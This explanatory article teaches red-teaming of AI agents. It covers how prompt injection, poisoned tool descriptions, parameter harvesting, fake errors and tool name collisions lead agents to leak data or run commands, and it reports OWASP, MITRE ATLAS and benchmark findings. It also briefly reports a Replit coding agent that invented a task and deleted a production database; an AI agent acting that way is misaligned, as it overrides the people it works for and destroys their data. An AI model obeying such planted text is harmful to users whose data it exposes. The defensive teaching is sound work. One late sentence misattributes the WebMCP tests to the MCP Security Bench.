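# Red-Teaming AI Agents: Kinds of Tool Abuse and How Security Practitioners Are Taught Them

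## How an AI agent uses tools and what a red team tests

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, a program around it carries the action out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses again. The agent acts through tools, which are functions it can call to send an email, delete a file, query a database or run a command on a computer.

Unlike a chatbot, an agent can use tools. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a trip, for which a chatbot can only write a travel plan, while an agent can check the weather, buy the tickets and book the hotel. This ability creates a security problem, because someone who can steer the agent's choice of action can use its tools to do harm without breaking into the mailbox or database behind them. An agent can also do damage by mistake. A red team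 is a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission to find such failures before an outsider does.

### One task, step by step

For example, a small company might have an agent that helps its accounts department. A clerk asks it to tell a supplier, Northgate Paper, when the company will pay invoice 1042. The agent has two tools, one that looks up an invoice and one that sends an email.

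First the program around the model gathers the tool definitions. A tool definition consists of a name, a description and a list of parameters, and the model has nothing else to go on, since it never sees the code behind the tool. The definition of the email tool might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "description": "Send an email to one recipient.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
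    "properties": {
      "to": { "type": "string" },
      "subject": { "type": "string" },
      "body": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["to", "subject", "body"]
  }
}
```

The program joins the definitions to the company's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the clerk's request, and sends the whole to the model. The payment date is nowhere in that text, so the model writes a call to the lookup tool, with the invoice number as its argument. The program runs the lookup. Back come the payment date, the supplier's address and whatever else the record holds. The program adds this result to the text and sends everything to the model a second time, and the model now writes another tool call:

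```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "send_email",
    "arguments": {
      "to": "accounts@northgate.example",
      "subject": "Invoice 1042",
      "body": "We will pay invoice 1042 on 14 November."
    }
  }
}
```

The program sends the email and returns a short confirmation. On the third pass, the model writes a sentence for the clerk confirming that the email has been sent, with no tool call, and the loop ends.

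The model only wrote text; the program sent the email. *MCP Tools*, an article from the software company Elastic by Beretta, Carlock and Pease, breaks a similar exchange into ten steps. In one step that matters a great deal for security, some programs pause after the model writes a call and ask the user to accept it. If the program has no such pause, or the user has switched it off, the program sends the email without asking.

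### What the Model Context Protocol adds

Before there was a standard for connecting models to tools, developers often had to build each connection by hand. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic proposed in November 2024, is an open standard for these connections. A server offers tools. A client, the part of the agent program that connects to servers, uses one standard request to list the tools and another to run one. The two samples above follow the MCP format but omit the request number and version data. With MCP, the lookup tool could run on the accounting vendor's server and the email tool on another provider's, and the company would not have to write special code for either. The project's release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits, although automated builds can inflate this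 count.

This convenience also lets outsiders write some of the tool definitions. When a company connects an outsider's server, the model may read that outsider's text at the start of every task. The text can change later because the standard lets a server announce a new list of tools at any time.

The current specification, in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires servers to validate inputs and control access. It also requires clients to treat "annotations", a server's optional claims about how its tool behaves, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It only recommends that there always be a person who can refuse a call. The wording is "should", which in technical standards allows a developer who has a reason to skip the approval step to do so.

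### One stream of text

On its second pass through the accounts task, the model receives a single text containing the company's instructions, the tool definitions, the clerk's request, the first tool call and the invoice record. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to give some parts more weight. But the marks are also text, and an attacker can imitate them.

In a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C compared prompt injection with an older weakness. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can fully prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation. It predicts the next token (a word or piece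 of a word) from all the tokens before it, and a sentence from an invoice enters that prediction in the same way as a sentence from the company. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete cure.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker is the user and types the text in, and indirect when the text arrives in data that the agent reads while working for someone else. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect kind and demonstrated it on real products. In one demonstration, text invisible to human visitors on a web page steered Microsoft's Bing Chat when the user had the assistant open beside the page. Emails, shared documents and code repositories can carry such text too. In the accounts department, it could be in the notes field of an invoice. When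 the clerk asks about the payment date, the model also reads the note and may then use the email tool to write to someone the clerk never named.

Indirect attacks succeeded far more often than direct ones in a public contest that the security company Gray Swan AI ran in the spring of 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute as a sponsor. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models with simulated tools. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect ones in 27.1%. When the goal was a forbidden action rather than forbidden text, the rates were 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for indirect ones. Entrants chose their own targets and methods, so this was not a controlled comparison. One of the most common methods was to disguise the attacker's text as a new system prompt, using imitation markers,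 and variants of it worked against every model.

David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using permissions they lack themselves. The argument is that a language model can't be repaired the way an ordinary confused deputy can, so the designer should assume that an attacker will sometimes choose the tool calls and should use ordinary code to limit what those calls can do. David C also passes on a rule of thumb from an online discussion that a model should have only a party's privileges while it processes text from that party. Applied strictly, this rule would break the accounts task, because a supplier has no right to send email from the company's account. A workable compromise would let the agent email only the address in the company's own supplier register.

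### Where an attacker can write and a defender can check

The accounts agent takes in text at four points, and different people can write at each.

| Entry point | Who might write there | What the defender can check |
|---|---|---|
| User message | The clerk, or someone who has taken over the clerk's account | Who has logged in, and what that person may do |
| Tool definition | Whoever runs the tool server | The wording before first use, and every later change |
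| Tool result | Anyone who supplies the data, such as a supplier filling in an invoice | The content of the result, and which tools stay available once the model has read it |
| Stored document | Anyone who can upload or edit a file | Who wrote the file, and whether the task needs it |

A stored document also reaches the model through a tool result. It has its own row because an attacker can plant it weeks in advance, and may never have met the user whose request triggers the attack.

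The defender can also stop an attack just before the program runs a tool call. *OWASP FinBot Lab* (Oakley and Modalavalasa, 2026), a workshop on attacking and defending a fictional finance system, teaches participants to put a check there because every attack in its exercises ends in a tool call. Such a check outside the model is called a guardrail. For the accounts agent, a few lines of code could block emails to any address that isn't in the supplier register. This check would still let through an email to Northgate Paper that gave the wrong date or included another supplier's bank details.

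A person who reads each call before approving it might catch those, but Beretta and colleagues observe that users of agents now tend to accept calls without checking each one. They also recommend least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task needs. Of the protections described here, this one takes the least effort. An agent that reports payment dates doesn't need a tool that deletes files, and an attacker can't abuse a tool the agent doesn't have. Logs help after an attack and sometimes during one. David C advises watching for failed tool calls in particular, because an attacker will probably need several tries to refine the attack.

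### An authorised assessment

An assessment begins with written permission from the system's owner, which names the systems, the accounts and the dates. Without it, the same work is a crime in many countries. The scope is harder to define for agents because their tools reach into other people's systems. The company can permit an attack on its own agent, but not on its email provider or on Northgate Paper. For high-risk systems, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording the attacker's assumed position (insider or outsider), the tools within reach, how far the team may deceive people, and what will count as success. Setting the success criteria in advance prevents the team from choosing them to fit its findings.

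The team then builds an isolated copy of the system and fills it with synthetic data, such as invented suppliers and bank details. The copy's email tool writes to a local file instead of sending messages over the internet. The model, system prompt and tool definitions should match the real ones, or the results will not carry over to the real system.

The team next inventories the agent's tools and the permissions behind them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as comparing what the agent can actually do with what its documentation declares, including undeclared tools and parameters outside their stated range. For example, the team might find that the lookup tool, which should return one invoice, returns all of them if the invoice number is blank.

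That discovery suggests the hypothesis that a supplier who controls the notes field can make the agent email other suppliers' bank details out of the company. A hypothesis should be specific enough that a test could show it to be false. Lists of attack categories, such as the one in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), suggest more hypotheses. To test the notes-field hypothesis, the team first runs the clerk's request on a clean invoice to see how the agent normally behaves. The team then puts its test text in the notes field and makes the same request several times, since a model can respond differently to identical input. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using a second model to generate many candidate attacks and leaving to human testers the attacks that need several steps or an understanding of the context.

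Throughout, the team records a trace of every tool call with its arguments, every result, and everything the agent reads from or writes to its memory. A developer needs the trace to see which part failed. In the leak, the lookup tool returned too much, the model followed the note, and the email tool accepted an unknown address. Fixing any one of these might have prevented it. The written finding, in the format of *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), gives the evidence, the type of risk, the severity, a remedy, and the exact exchange that established the problem.

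Here the company could restrict the lookup tool to one invoice and the email tool to registered addresses. It could also add a warning to the system prompt, which is easier but gives weaker protection because the warning is only more text in the same stream. The team then repeats both the attack and the clerk's harmless request, because a fix that blocks every email would stop the attack but make the agent useless. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises turning each successful attack into an automatic test that every later version must pass, since a new model or tool can reintroduce an old vulnerability.

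### Judging actions and counting successes

Testers can check a chatbot for forbidden text by reading its replies, but an agent can do harm through its tool calls while its reply looks harmless. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second Gray Swan contest built around this problem. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and text hidden in a marketing email leads the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A content filter would not flag that summary, so the organisers had a program compare the agent's tool calls with the forbidden action. In most scenarios, a second judge also scored whether the reply concealed what had happened.

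The usual measure in such tests is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. If a team gives the accounts agent 200 test invoices and the agent emails out the bank details in 6 cases, the rate is 6/200, or 3%.

Both numbers depend on what counts as a success and what the successes are divided by. In this second contest, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, 8.5%, counting only attacks that met every condition, including concealment. The rate was about 16% when only the check on tool calls was applied. Across all models, entrants made 271,588 attempts, formally submitted 67,634 of them for judging, and succeeded 8,648 times, which is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues divide by attempts, whereas the organisers of the earlier contest divided by user sessions, so the percentages from the two contests are not directly comparable.

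Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with attacks succeeding in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, but those successes covered 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final count. Entrants knew more than most real attackers do, since they could read the conversation in advance and knew which tool call they had to produce. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit, but only for attacks that succeed within a single turn, because the contest did not test attackers who read the agent's answer and try again in the same conversation.

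## How OWASP, MITRE and the Cloud Security Alliance classify tool abuse

Red teams usually label their findings with terms from a published catalogue, so that other people can compare them with similar cases and look up known defences. Courses label their exercises the same way. Most of the labels come from three organisations, each of which sorts its entries differently. OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a non-profit community that publishes software security guidance, sorts them by risk. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, sorts them by what attackers do, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, sorts them by what a tester should check.

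An invented incident makes the differences easier to see. An online shop's support agent has three tools for reading support tickets, looking up customer records and sending email. An outsider submits a ticket containing an instruction for the model. When an employee asks the agent to deal with the ticket, the agent looks up another customer's record and emails it to the outsider. The shop had given the agent permission to make all of these calls.

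### OWASP's list of risks

OWASP released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. OWASP (2025) reports that the list took more than a year of research and review, with input from over 100 people in industry and research. Each risk has a code from ASI01 to ASI10, after the Agentic Security Initiative, the group that wrote the list. OWASP also offers FinBot, the system from the workshop mentioned earlier, for practicing the skills.

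Tool abuse has its own entry, "Tool Misuse and Exploitation", or ASI02. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by the list's co-lead, defines it as cases where agents "misuse legitimate tools using prompt manipulation or privilege control". This may leak data, cause unsafe operations, alter outputs or hijack a workflow. The slide is marked "Release Candidate", so the final document may word the definition differently.

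The example in the slides is a tool that accepts requests in ordinary language, such as one to clean out old items and report on the result. An attacker supplies input that leads the agent to treat valid records as old. The agent deletes them, then uses its email tool to send the deletion report, with the affected data, to someone outside. Sotiropoulos calls this chain "in-policy" because the agent has permission for both actions, so a system that only checks permissions would allow them. Snyk's *Agentic tool misuse and exploitation*, a fifteen-minute lesson from a security company, also teaches the category as harm that can happen while the agent stays entirely within its permissions.

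An early draft of the entry, M and Goodman's *Update ASI02_Tool_Misuse_and_Exploitation .md*, has more examples. The first is an email summariser that can also send and delete messages without asking the user. Another agent passes the model's output unchecked to a command shell. A third calls an expensive service repeatedly until it runs up a large bill or the service fails. A reviewer of the draft suggested a case with no attacker, where an agent picks up a wrong figure while browsing and enters it in the company's accounts, using a tool that works as designed and that the agent is allowed to use.

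### The borders of ASI02

Goal hijack (ASI01) is the category closest to tool misuse (ASI02). Sotiropoulos illustrates it with a variant of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An attacker sends an email with a hidden instruction, the user later asks for a summary of the thread, and the agent collects earlier emails and attachments and sends them out. ASI01 describes how the attacker took control, but the agent did the harm by using a tool to send the data, so the incident also fits ASI02. A finding should carry both codes, because a developer who sees only ASI01 may work on filtering emails and leave the sending tool unchanged.

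The boundary between tool misuse and identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) was more disputed. One reviewer of the draft asked whether the over-equipped email summariser was simply a permissions problem. The reply was that it certainly was one, but that it also belonged under tool misuse because an agent chooses among all its tools as it works. The discussion also produced a test for cases with two agents. The problem is identity abuse if agent A pretends to be someone else, with a stolen token or a forged signature, and tool misuse if A only persuades agent B to do something B was already allowed to do. If A does both, identity is the primary cause.

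This test conflicts with some of OWASP's own labels. M and Goodman list the "cross-agent confused deputy" under ASI02, but the slides use "confused deputy" for their ASI03 example. In that example, a coding assistant's powerful access token leaks to a lesser agent during a handover, and an attacker gets that agent to make a private code repository public. Both are confused deputies in the ordinary sense, but they differ under the test because the lesser agent was never meant to have the token. A tester therefore has to find out whose credentials the agent used before choosing a code.

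The draft has a clear rule for separating supply chain vulnerabilities (ASI04) from ASI02. ASI02 covers cases where "the agent is granted a legitimate, trusted tool but uses it unsafely", and ASI04 covers tools that are themselves poisoned, fake or malicious. The rule is harder to apply to text that a tool returns. In the slides' ASI04 example, an attacker tampers with the metadata or parameters of a tool for GitHub, the code-hosting site, so that its output suggests further actions, and the agent carries them out with its own credentials. If the same suggestion had been in a document that a legitimate tool fetched, the case would fall under ASI01 or ASI02. The model receives much the same text either way, so choosing the right code requires investigating who wrote the text and where.

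Unexpected code execution (ASI05) covers agents that write or run unsafe code. Sotiropoulos describes a demonstration in which Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent, visited a page controlled by an attacker and followed an instruction there to download and run a script. The script broke out of its container, the isolated environment meant to hold it, and ran on the host computer. ASI02 would fit here too, because the command shell was one of the agent's legitimate tools. A separate category is still useful because an attacker who can run arbitrary commands is not limited to the agent's tools, as one who controls only its email tool would be.

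The other five risks are poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, failures that spread from one agent to another, people's excessive trust in agents, and rogue agents. Even the rogue agent risk overlaps with tool misuse. Its example is a coding agent from the software company Replit that invented a maintenance task for itself and then deleted a production database. No attacker was involved, and the agent used a command it was able to run.

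It is less clear where chained calls belong. M and Goodman's draft included an agent that reads a database, exports the result to a file and emails the file to an outside address. A reviewer thought this example belonged under ASI03, and someone replied that it could be removed. The January slides still include the idea, describing ASI02 as covering legitimate tools "used in harmful sequences".

### Excessive agency and its changing number

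OWASP also has an older Top 10 for language model applications in general, which courses often cite for tool abuse because it has an entry on excessive agency. An agent has excessive agency when it has more tools, permissions or freedom to act than its task needs. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines this as the vulnerability that lets a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output lead to damaging actions, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction", so it covers mistakes as well as attacks. Excessive agency can exist before any tool is misused. The shop's agent had it from the day someone let it open any customer's record, but tool misuse began only when it opened the wrong one.

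LLM06 is the code for excessive agency in the 2025 edition. OWASP (2026) mentions updated rankings in its announcement of the 2026 edition, and SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists prompt injection first, sensitive information disclosure second and excessive agency third. Supply chain risks were third in 2025, with the code LLM03, so a course label that reads "LLM03" needs a year beside it. The agentic list has a milder version of this problem because the slides call ASI01 both "Agent Goal Hijack" and "Agent Behavior Hijack", so the number is a safer reference than the name.

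According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's ranking because practitioners thought the threat had grown considerably. The ranking is useful evidence of what worries them. It would be a poor basis for estimating how often agents go wrong, because a higher rank doesn't mean that OWASP counted more incidents.

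### MITRE's catalogue of techniques

MITRE's catalogue, ATLAS, follows the pattern of ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as getting in, staying in or taking data out, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Most techniques have an ID that begins with AML.T. An analyst records an incident as a series of techniques, each listed under its tactic.

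In AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053), an attacker gets an agent to call a tool on the attacker's behalf, for any purpose. Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) is narrower. The attacker gets private data out by having the agent put it in the arguments of a call that sends or writes something. In the shop example, looking up the customer's record is AML.T0053 and sending the email is AML.T0086. In AI Agent Tool Poisoning, the attacker tampers with a tool, and the agent carries out the attack by using the tool normally.

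The exfiltration technique entered ATLAS in October 2025, when MITRE and the security company Zenity added 14 techniques and sub-techniques for agents. Others in the group involve poisoning an agent's memory and changing its configuration. By early 2026, ATLAS also covered tool poisoning, stealing credentials through an agent's tools, and destroying data through tool calls.

Some of the newer entries went into use at once, in an investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers with access to their files, accounts and messages. MITRE (2026) examined four incidents dated between 25 January and 3 February 2026:

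- A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the public internet. The configuration file held credentials for other services, and instructions typed into the chat window led to full control of the container in which the agent ran.
- Researchers published a poisoned "skill", an add-on that extends what OpenClaw can do, in a public registry. A hidden prompt in it allowed them to run code on the user's computer. Weaknesses in an API (a programming interface) made the skill look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.
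- Another researcher built a web link that gave an attacker control of the user's computer after a single click. The attack changed OpenClaw's settings, and could switch off the step in which the user confirms an action.
- The security company HiddenLayer showed that a web page could take lasting control of the agent, using text that imitated OpenClaw's own control markers.

In the HiddenLayer case, the agent reads a web page and follows the text on it, which ATLAS records as indirect prompt injection under the execution tactic. The agent then calls a tool that runs commands without restriction, which is AI Agent Tool Invocation. The script plants instructions that will appear in later system prompts, and the closest entry for this is AI Agent Context Poisoning, under persistence. From then on, the attacker can send new commands from a remote server. This mapping helps an analyst see that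 filtering web pages would act on the first stage and restricting the command tool would act on the second, but neither would clean up an agent whose prompts already contain the planted text.

Across the four incidents, MITRE most often found direct and indirect prompt injection, tool invocation and changes to the agent's configuration. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) calls the recurring techniques "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on". If that is right, blocking a few of them would stop many different attacks.

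The evidence for this is thin, though, because all four incidents were the work of security researchers, on one product, within ten days. They establish that these routes worked, but they are much weaker evidence of which routes criminals choose. MITRE partly makes up for this by rating how far each technique has got in practice. It rates exfiltration through an agent's tools as "Realized", which in ATLAS means that attackers have used it in a real incident, but rates the destruction of data through tool calls only as "Demonstrated". MITRE also describes seven techniques as new and unique to OpenClaw, but notes that all the techniques had been demonstrated or realised elsewhere, so "unique" can't mean that nobody had tried them before.

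The investigation's table of weaknesses and remedies may be its more useful part. Many of the weaknesses are permissions problems. A single agent reads untrusted material and also carries out high-privilege actions, add-on skills run with all of the agent's privileges, and nobody has to approve the deletion of files. For exfiltration, MITRE recommends human approval, guardrails and a limit on which tools the agent may call once untrusted data is involved. For changes to the agent's configuration, it lists the remedy as "Still Under Investigation". This gap is a problem because human approval gives no protection if an attacker can change the configuration to turn it off.

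### The Alliance's list of things to test

The Cloud Security Alliance published its Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide in May 2025, before OWASP's agentic list and before the October additions to ATLAS. It is closer to a tester's work plan than to a catalogue. Its twelve categories each give the tester something to find out:

| Category | What the tester tries to find out |
|---|---|
| Authorisation and control hijacking | Whether someone can command the agent, or use its permissions, without the right to do so |
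| Checker-out-of-the-loop | Whether people and automatic checks get a warning in time to step in |
| Critical system interaction | Whether the agent can cause harm in equipment or essential services |
| Goal and instruction manipulation | Whether an attacker can change what the agent is trying to do |
| Hallucination exploitation | Whether an attacker can make use of the agent's false statements |
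| Impact chain and blast radius | How far the damage spreads from one compromised agent |
| Knowledge base poisoning | Whether false material in reference documents changes the agent's behaviour |
| Memory and context manipulation | Whether an attacker can plant or remove what the agent carries between steps |
| Multi-agent exploitation | Whether one agent can mislead another |
| Resource and service exhaustion | Whether someone can make the agent use up money or computing capacity |
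| Supply chain and dependency attacks | Whether an outside component can compromise the agent |
| Untraceability | Whether the logs show who caused each action |

The category most directly related to tools is authorisation and control hijacking. It includes commands from unauthorised people and permissions that outlast their intended task. A team could test the shop's support agent for these in an isolated copy with invented customers.

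The team first lists what each person may get the agent to do. A customer may see their own orders. An employee may open the record of the customer whose ticket is on the screen, and a supervisor may also approve refunds. Without this list, nobody can tell a successful attack from an ordinary request. The team then has the agent handle a normal ticket from each account and saves the traces.

Next, a tester logs in as a customer and asks for something only an employee may have, first in the chat and then in the text of a ticket that an employee will open. To check for leftover permissions, the team lets the agent approve one refund on a supervisor's authority, closes that task, and then uses an employee's account to request a second refund. If the second refund goes through, the agent has kept a permission it should have lost.

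In each test, the team judges the outcome by the tool logs rather than the agent's reply. The Cloud Security Alliance gives similar advice in its evaluation of PyRIT, a tool for automating such attacks.

The two tests need different numbers of attempts. Ordinary code decides whether a refund permission has expired, so one failure that the team can reproduce is enough to prove a defect. The test with text in a ticket depends on the model, so it needs repeated runs and an attack success rate. The finding should list the account, the permission and the call that the system should have refused.

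### The shop's incident under all three

| What happened | OWASP | MITRE ATLAS | Cloud Security Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model followed text in the ticket | ASI01, goal hijack | Indirect prompt injection | Goal and instruction manipulation |
| The agent opened another customer's record | ASI02, tool misuse | AI Agent Tool Invocation | Authorisation and control hijacking |
| The agent emailed the record to the outsider | ASI02, tool misuse | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Impact chain and blast radius |
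| Nobody had to approve the email | Excessive agency, on the list for language models | No technique, but human approval is a listed remedy | Checker-out-of-the-loop |

The three frameworks classify the start of the attack in much the same way. MITRE's ATLAS classifies the later steps most precisely, with a separate entry for the theft, while OWASP's ASI02 covers both tool calls and would also cover a deletion. The Alliance's categories are the most helpful before an incident, because testers who follow them examine approvals and logs that an attacker never touches.

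Small changes in the facts can alter the labels even when the same customer data leaks. If the company that supplies the ticket tool had put the instruction in the tool definition, the case would fall under supply chain vulnerabilities in OWASP, tool poisoning in ATLAS and dependency attacks in the Alliance's guide. If the agent had opened the record with a supervisor's leftover login, OWASP's ASI03 would apply.

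Accidents fit these classifications less well. Suppose that, with no attacker involved, an agent confuses two customers named Smith and sends one of them the other's record. ATLAS has no technique for this because its entries describe what an adversary does. OWASP's definition of excessive agency easily covers it. The Alliance's guide deals mainly with attackers, but testing how many records the agent can reach would be just as useful for accidents.

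None of the three treats the combination of calls as a separate fault. The shop needs agents that can look up records and send email. Its mistake was having no rule that a record may be sent only to the customer it describes. ATLAS lists the two calls one after the other and ASI02 mentions harmful sequences, but a developer who looked up each technique separately could restrict two useful tools and still not write that rule.

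For testing and teaching, it is more practical to sort tool abuse by what the developer has to fix. With altered definitions and results, someone has tampered with a tool's description or its output, and the agent acts on that text. The developer has to check where such text comes from and limit what it can trigger. Chained calls are each acceptable but do harm together, so the developer needs a rule about the sequence. Excessive permissions let the agent do things its task doesn't require, and the fix is to remove them. The shop has all of these problems. The ticket carried an outsider's instruction, the lookup and the email together caused a leak, and the agent could open other customers' records when it only had to answer one customer's ticket.

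## Altered tool definitions and results: the MCP Security Bench experiments

Whoever runs a tool server can change both the definitions an agent reads before a call and the results it reads afterwards. Tool poisoning means placing instructions or misleading claims in a definition, and MITRE lists it as a separate technique. In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often altered definitions and results led ten models to act for an attacker.

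In the MCP Security Bench experiments, the attacker runs an MCP server and has listed it on a public platform, where a user found it and connected it to an agent. The attacker controls everything about the server's tools but can't alter the user's request or the model. In one attack, the tools are benign, and the attacker has planted text in a file that one of them fetches.

### Tasks, tools and the measure of success

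The benchmark starts from 304 benign tools on 25 servers, chosen from the most used tools on Smithery, a platform for MCP servers. Zhang and colleagues checked that each tool worked as described. They then wrote 65 user tasks in ten settings, including travel, academic search and team management. A typical task is to summarise recent research in a field, which requires the agent to call a paper-search tool.

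MCP Security Bench built its attack tools by copying legitimate tools and changing the name, description, parameters or response, which produced 405 altered versions. It also defined six attacker goals, such as changing a phone number in a file or stopping a running program. Combining tasks, goals and altered tools gave about 2,000 test cases. The tools actually ran, and the agent also had ordinary tools for reading and writing files, so it could carry out a planted instruction.

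After each run, the researchers checked the workspace to see whether the attack had worked, for example whether the phone number had changed. To judge whether the agent had finished the user's own task, they looked in the logs for calls to the legitimate tools that the task needed. This second measure is lenient, because an agent that searched for the right papers but summarised them badly would still count as having finished.

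### What each attack exploits

An attacker can use a name collision while the agent is choosing a tool. The attacker's tool has the same description as a legitimate one and almost the same name, perhaps with a version number added. The model has little else to distinguish the two, so it may pick the wrong one. Another attack, preference manipulation, adds a line of praise to the copied description.

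An attacker can also put an instruction unrelated to the tool in its description. This can work even if the agent never calls that tool, because the model reads every definition at the start. Beretta and colleagues give the example of a daily quotation tool whose description includes an instruction to skim a fee from payments made with a different tool. The logs would show a payment but no call to the quotation tool. The FinBot workshop has an exercise of this kind with a poisoned email tool.

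An attacker can add an unneeded parameter to a tool's definition to collect information from the agent that fills in the arguments. Models tend to fill in every parameter in the definition so that the call is complete. Zhang and colleagues print examples in which the extra parameter is for the model's name. Beretta and colleagues tested a more intrusive version, a code-formatting tool with an extra parameter for "context". GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, filled it with part of its system prompt, a list of its tools, and details of the user's computer. The researchers warn that a suggestive parameter name may be enough, even without an explanation in the description.

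The remaining attacks work through the result:

- In user impersonation, the reply claims to come from the user, who supposedly has a new and more urgent task.
- In a false error, the reply claims that the call failed and that the agent must follow certain steps to get its answer.
- In tool transfer, the reply claims that the tool has been replaced and names another one, which carries out the actual attack.
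- In retrieval injection, an honest tool returns a file in which the attacker has planted an instruction.

| Stage | Attack used alone | Average success over ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | Instruction in the description | 20.2% |
| Filling in arguments | Unneeded parameter | 76.5% |
| Reading the result | User impersonation | 45.7% |
| Reading the result | False error | 39.2% |
| Reading the result | Instruction in a retrieved file | 20.0% |

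The 76.5% figure is good evidence that agents fill in parameters without checking why a tool needs them. But a model's name isn't secret, so the figure doesn't show that agents would hand over a password as often, although the Copilot example suggests that the habit extends to more sensitive material. The figure for retrieved files is weak because each model probably faced only about 20 test cases, given that the rates for individual models are all multiples of 5%.

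Name collision, preference manipulation and tool transfer only lead the agent to a malicious tool, so Zhang and colleagues tested them in combination with an attack that does damage. Only two of the seven combinations they report succeeded more often than the single attacks they contain, although the paper concludes that combined attacks do so in general. Putting an instruction in the tool's description succeeded 56.1% of the time when combined with user impersonation and 52.9% when combined with a false error. The other five combinations succeeded less often than the damaging attack alone. For example, the success rate of a false error fell from 39.2% to 30.4% when the attacker used praise to get the agent to choose the malicious tool, and to 14.6% when the attacker gave the tool a name similar to another tool's.

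The drop is expected, since the agent first has to choose the attacker's tool over a legitimate one. This is mildly reassuring for defenders, because agents often choose the legitimate tool when both are available. The danger is greater when the malicious tool is the only one for the job.

### More capable models were usually easier to attack

DeepSeek-V3.1 completed the most user tasks (86.4%) and had the highest attack success rate (60.9%). Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, completed 34.1% of tasks and had the lowest attack success rate (19.7%). Across all ten models, the correlation between task completion and attack success is about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

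Zhang and colleagues explain that an attack also requires the agent to call tools and follow instructions. An agent that can't edit a file for its user can't change the phone number for an attacker either. A weak model's low attack rate is therefore poor evidence that the model is cautious.

GPT-5 is the main exception. It finished 84.3% of tasks, but attacks succeeded only 37.2% of the time. That average conceals an enormous difference between stages:

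| Model | Instruction in description | Unneeded parameter | User impersonation | False error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.9% | 98.8% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 66.9% | 93.8% | 46.9% | 65.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 92.5% | 65.6% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.6% | 95.0% | 91.8% | 64.9% |

GPT-5 almost never obeyed instructions in a malicious tool's reply, but it obeyed about half of those in a tool's description. GPT-4o-mini obeyed instructions in replies more often than those in descriptions. One possible explanation is that the agent program puts tool definitions in the system prompt, and developers train newer models to give the system prompt more weight than tool results. A red team that tested GPT-5 only with malicious replies would wrongly report that it was nearly immune to malicious tools.

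Zhang and colleagues score each model by multiplying the share of tasks it finished by the share of attacks that failed. GPT-5 has the highest score of the ten, at 0.843 × (1 − 0.372), or about 53%. This score can hide large differences between models. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B both score about 27%, but Qwen3 8B finished 51% of tasks and 47% of attacks on it succeeded, while Llama finished 34% of tasks and 20% of attacks succeeded. Someone choosing a model for an agent that handles money would want to see the two rates separately.

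### The WebMCP study

In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) found similar weaknesses in newer models in a different setting. WebMCP lets a website offer tools directly to an agent working in the user's browser, so the agent doesn't have to navigate buttons and forms. Many sites also load scripts from other companies, for advertising or shared functions. In the study's threat model, an attacker controls one of these scripts and uses it to add or replace tools during a session.

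The MCP Security Bench experiments tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks: saving an article to a knowledge base, emailing a sales report, checking out at an online shop and updating a graphics driver. An attack counted as successful if the agent called the malicious tool and task data reached the attacker's server.

Replacing a legitimate tool with a malicious one of the same name worked 94% of the time. Registering the malicious tool first, under the name the legitimate one would use, worked every time. In both cases the agent finished fewer than a fifth of its tasks, which might alert the user. Lee and colleagues attribute the low completion rate to their malicious tool, which broke the workflow at its first step. A more careful attacker could return a believable result.

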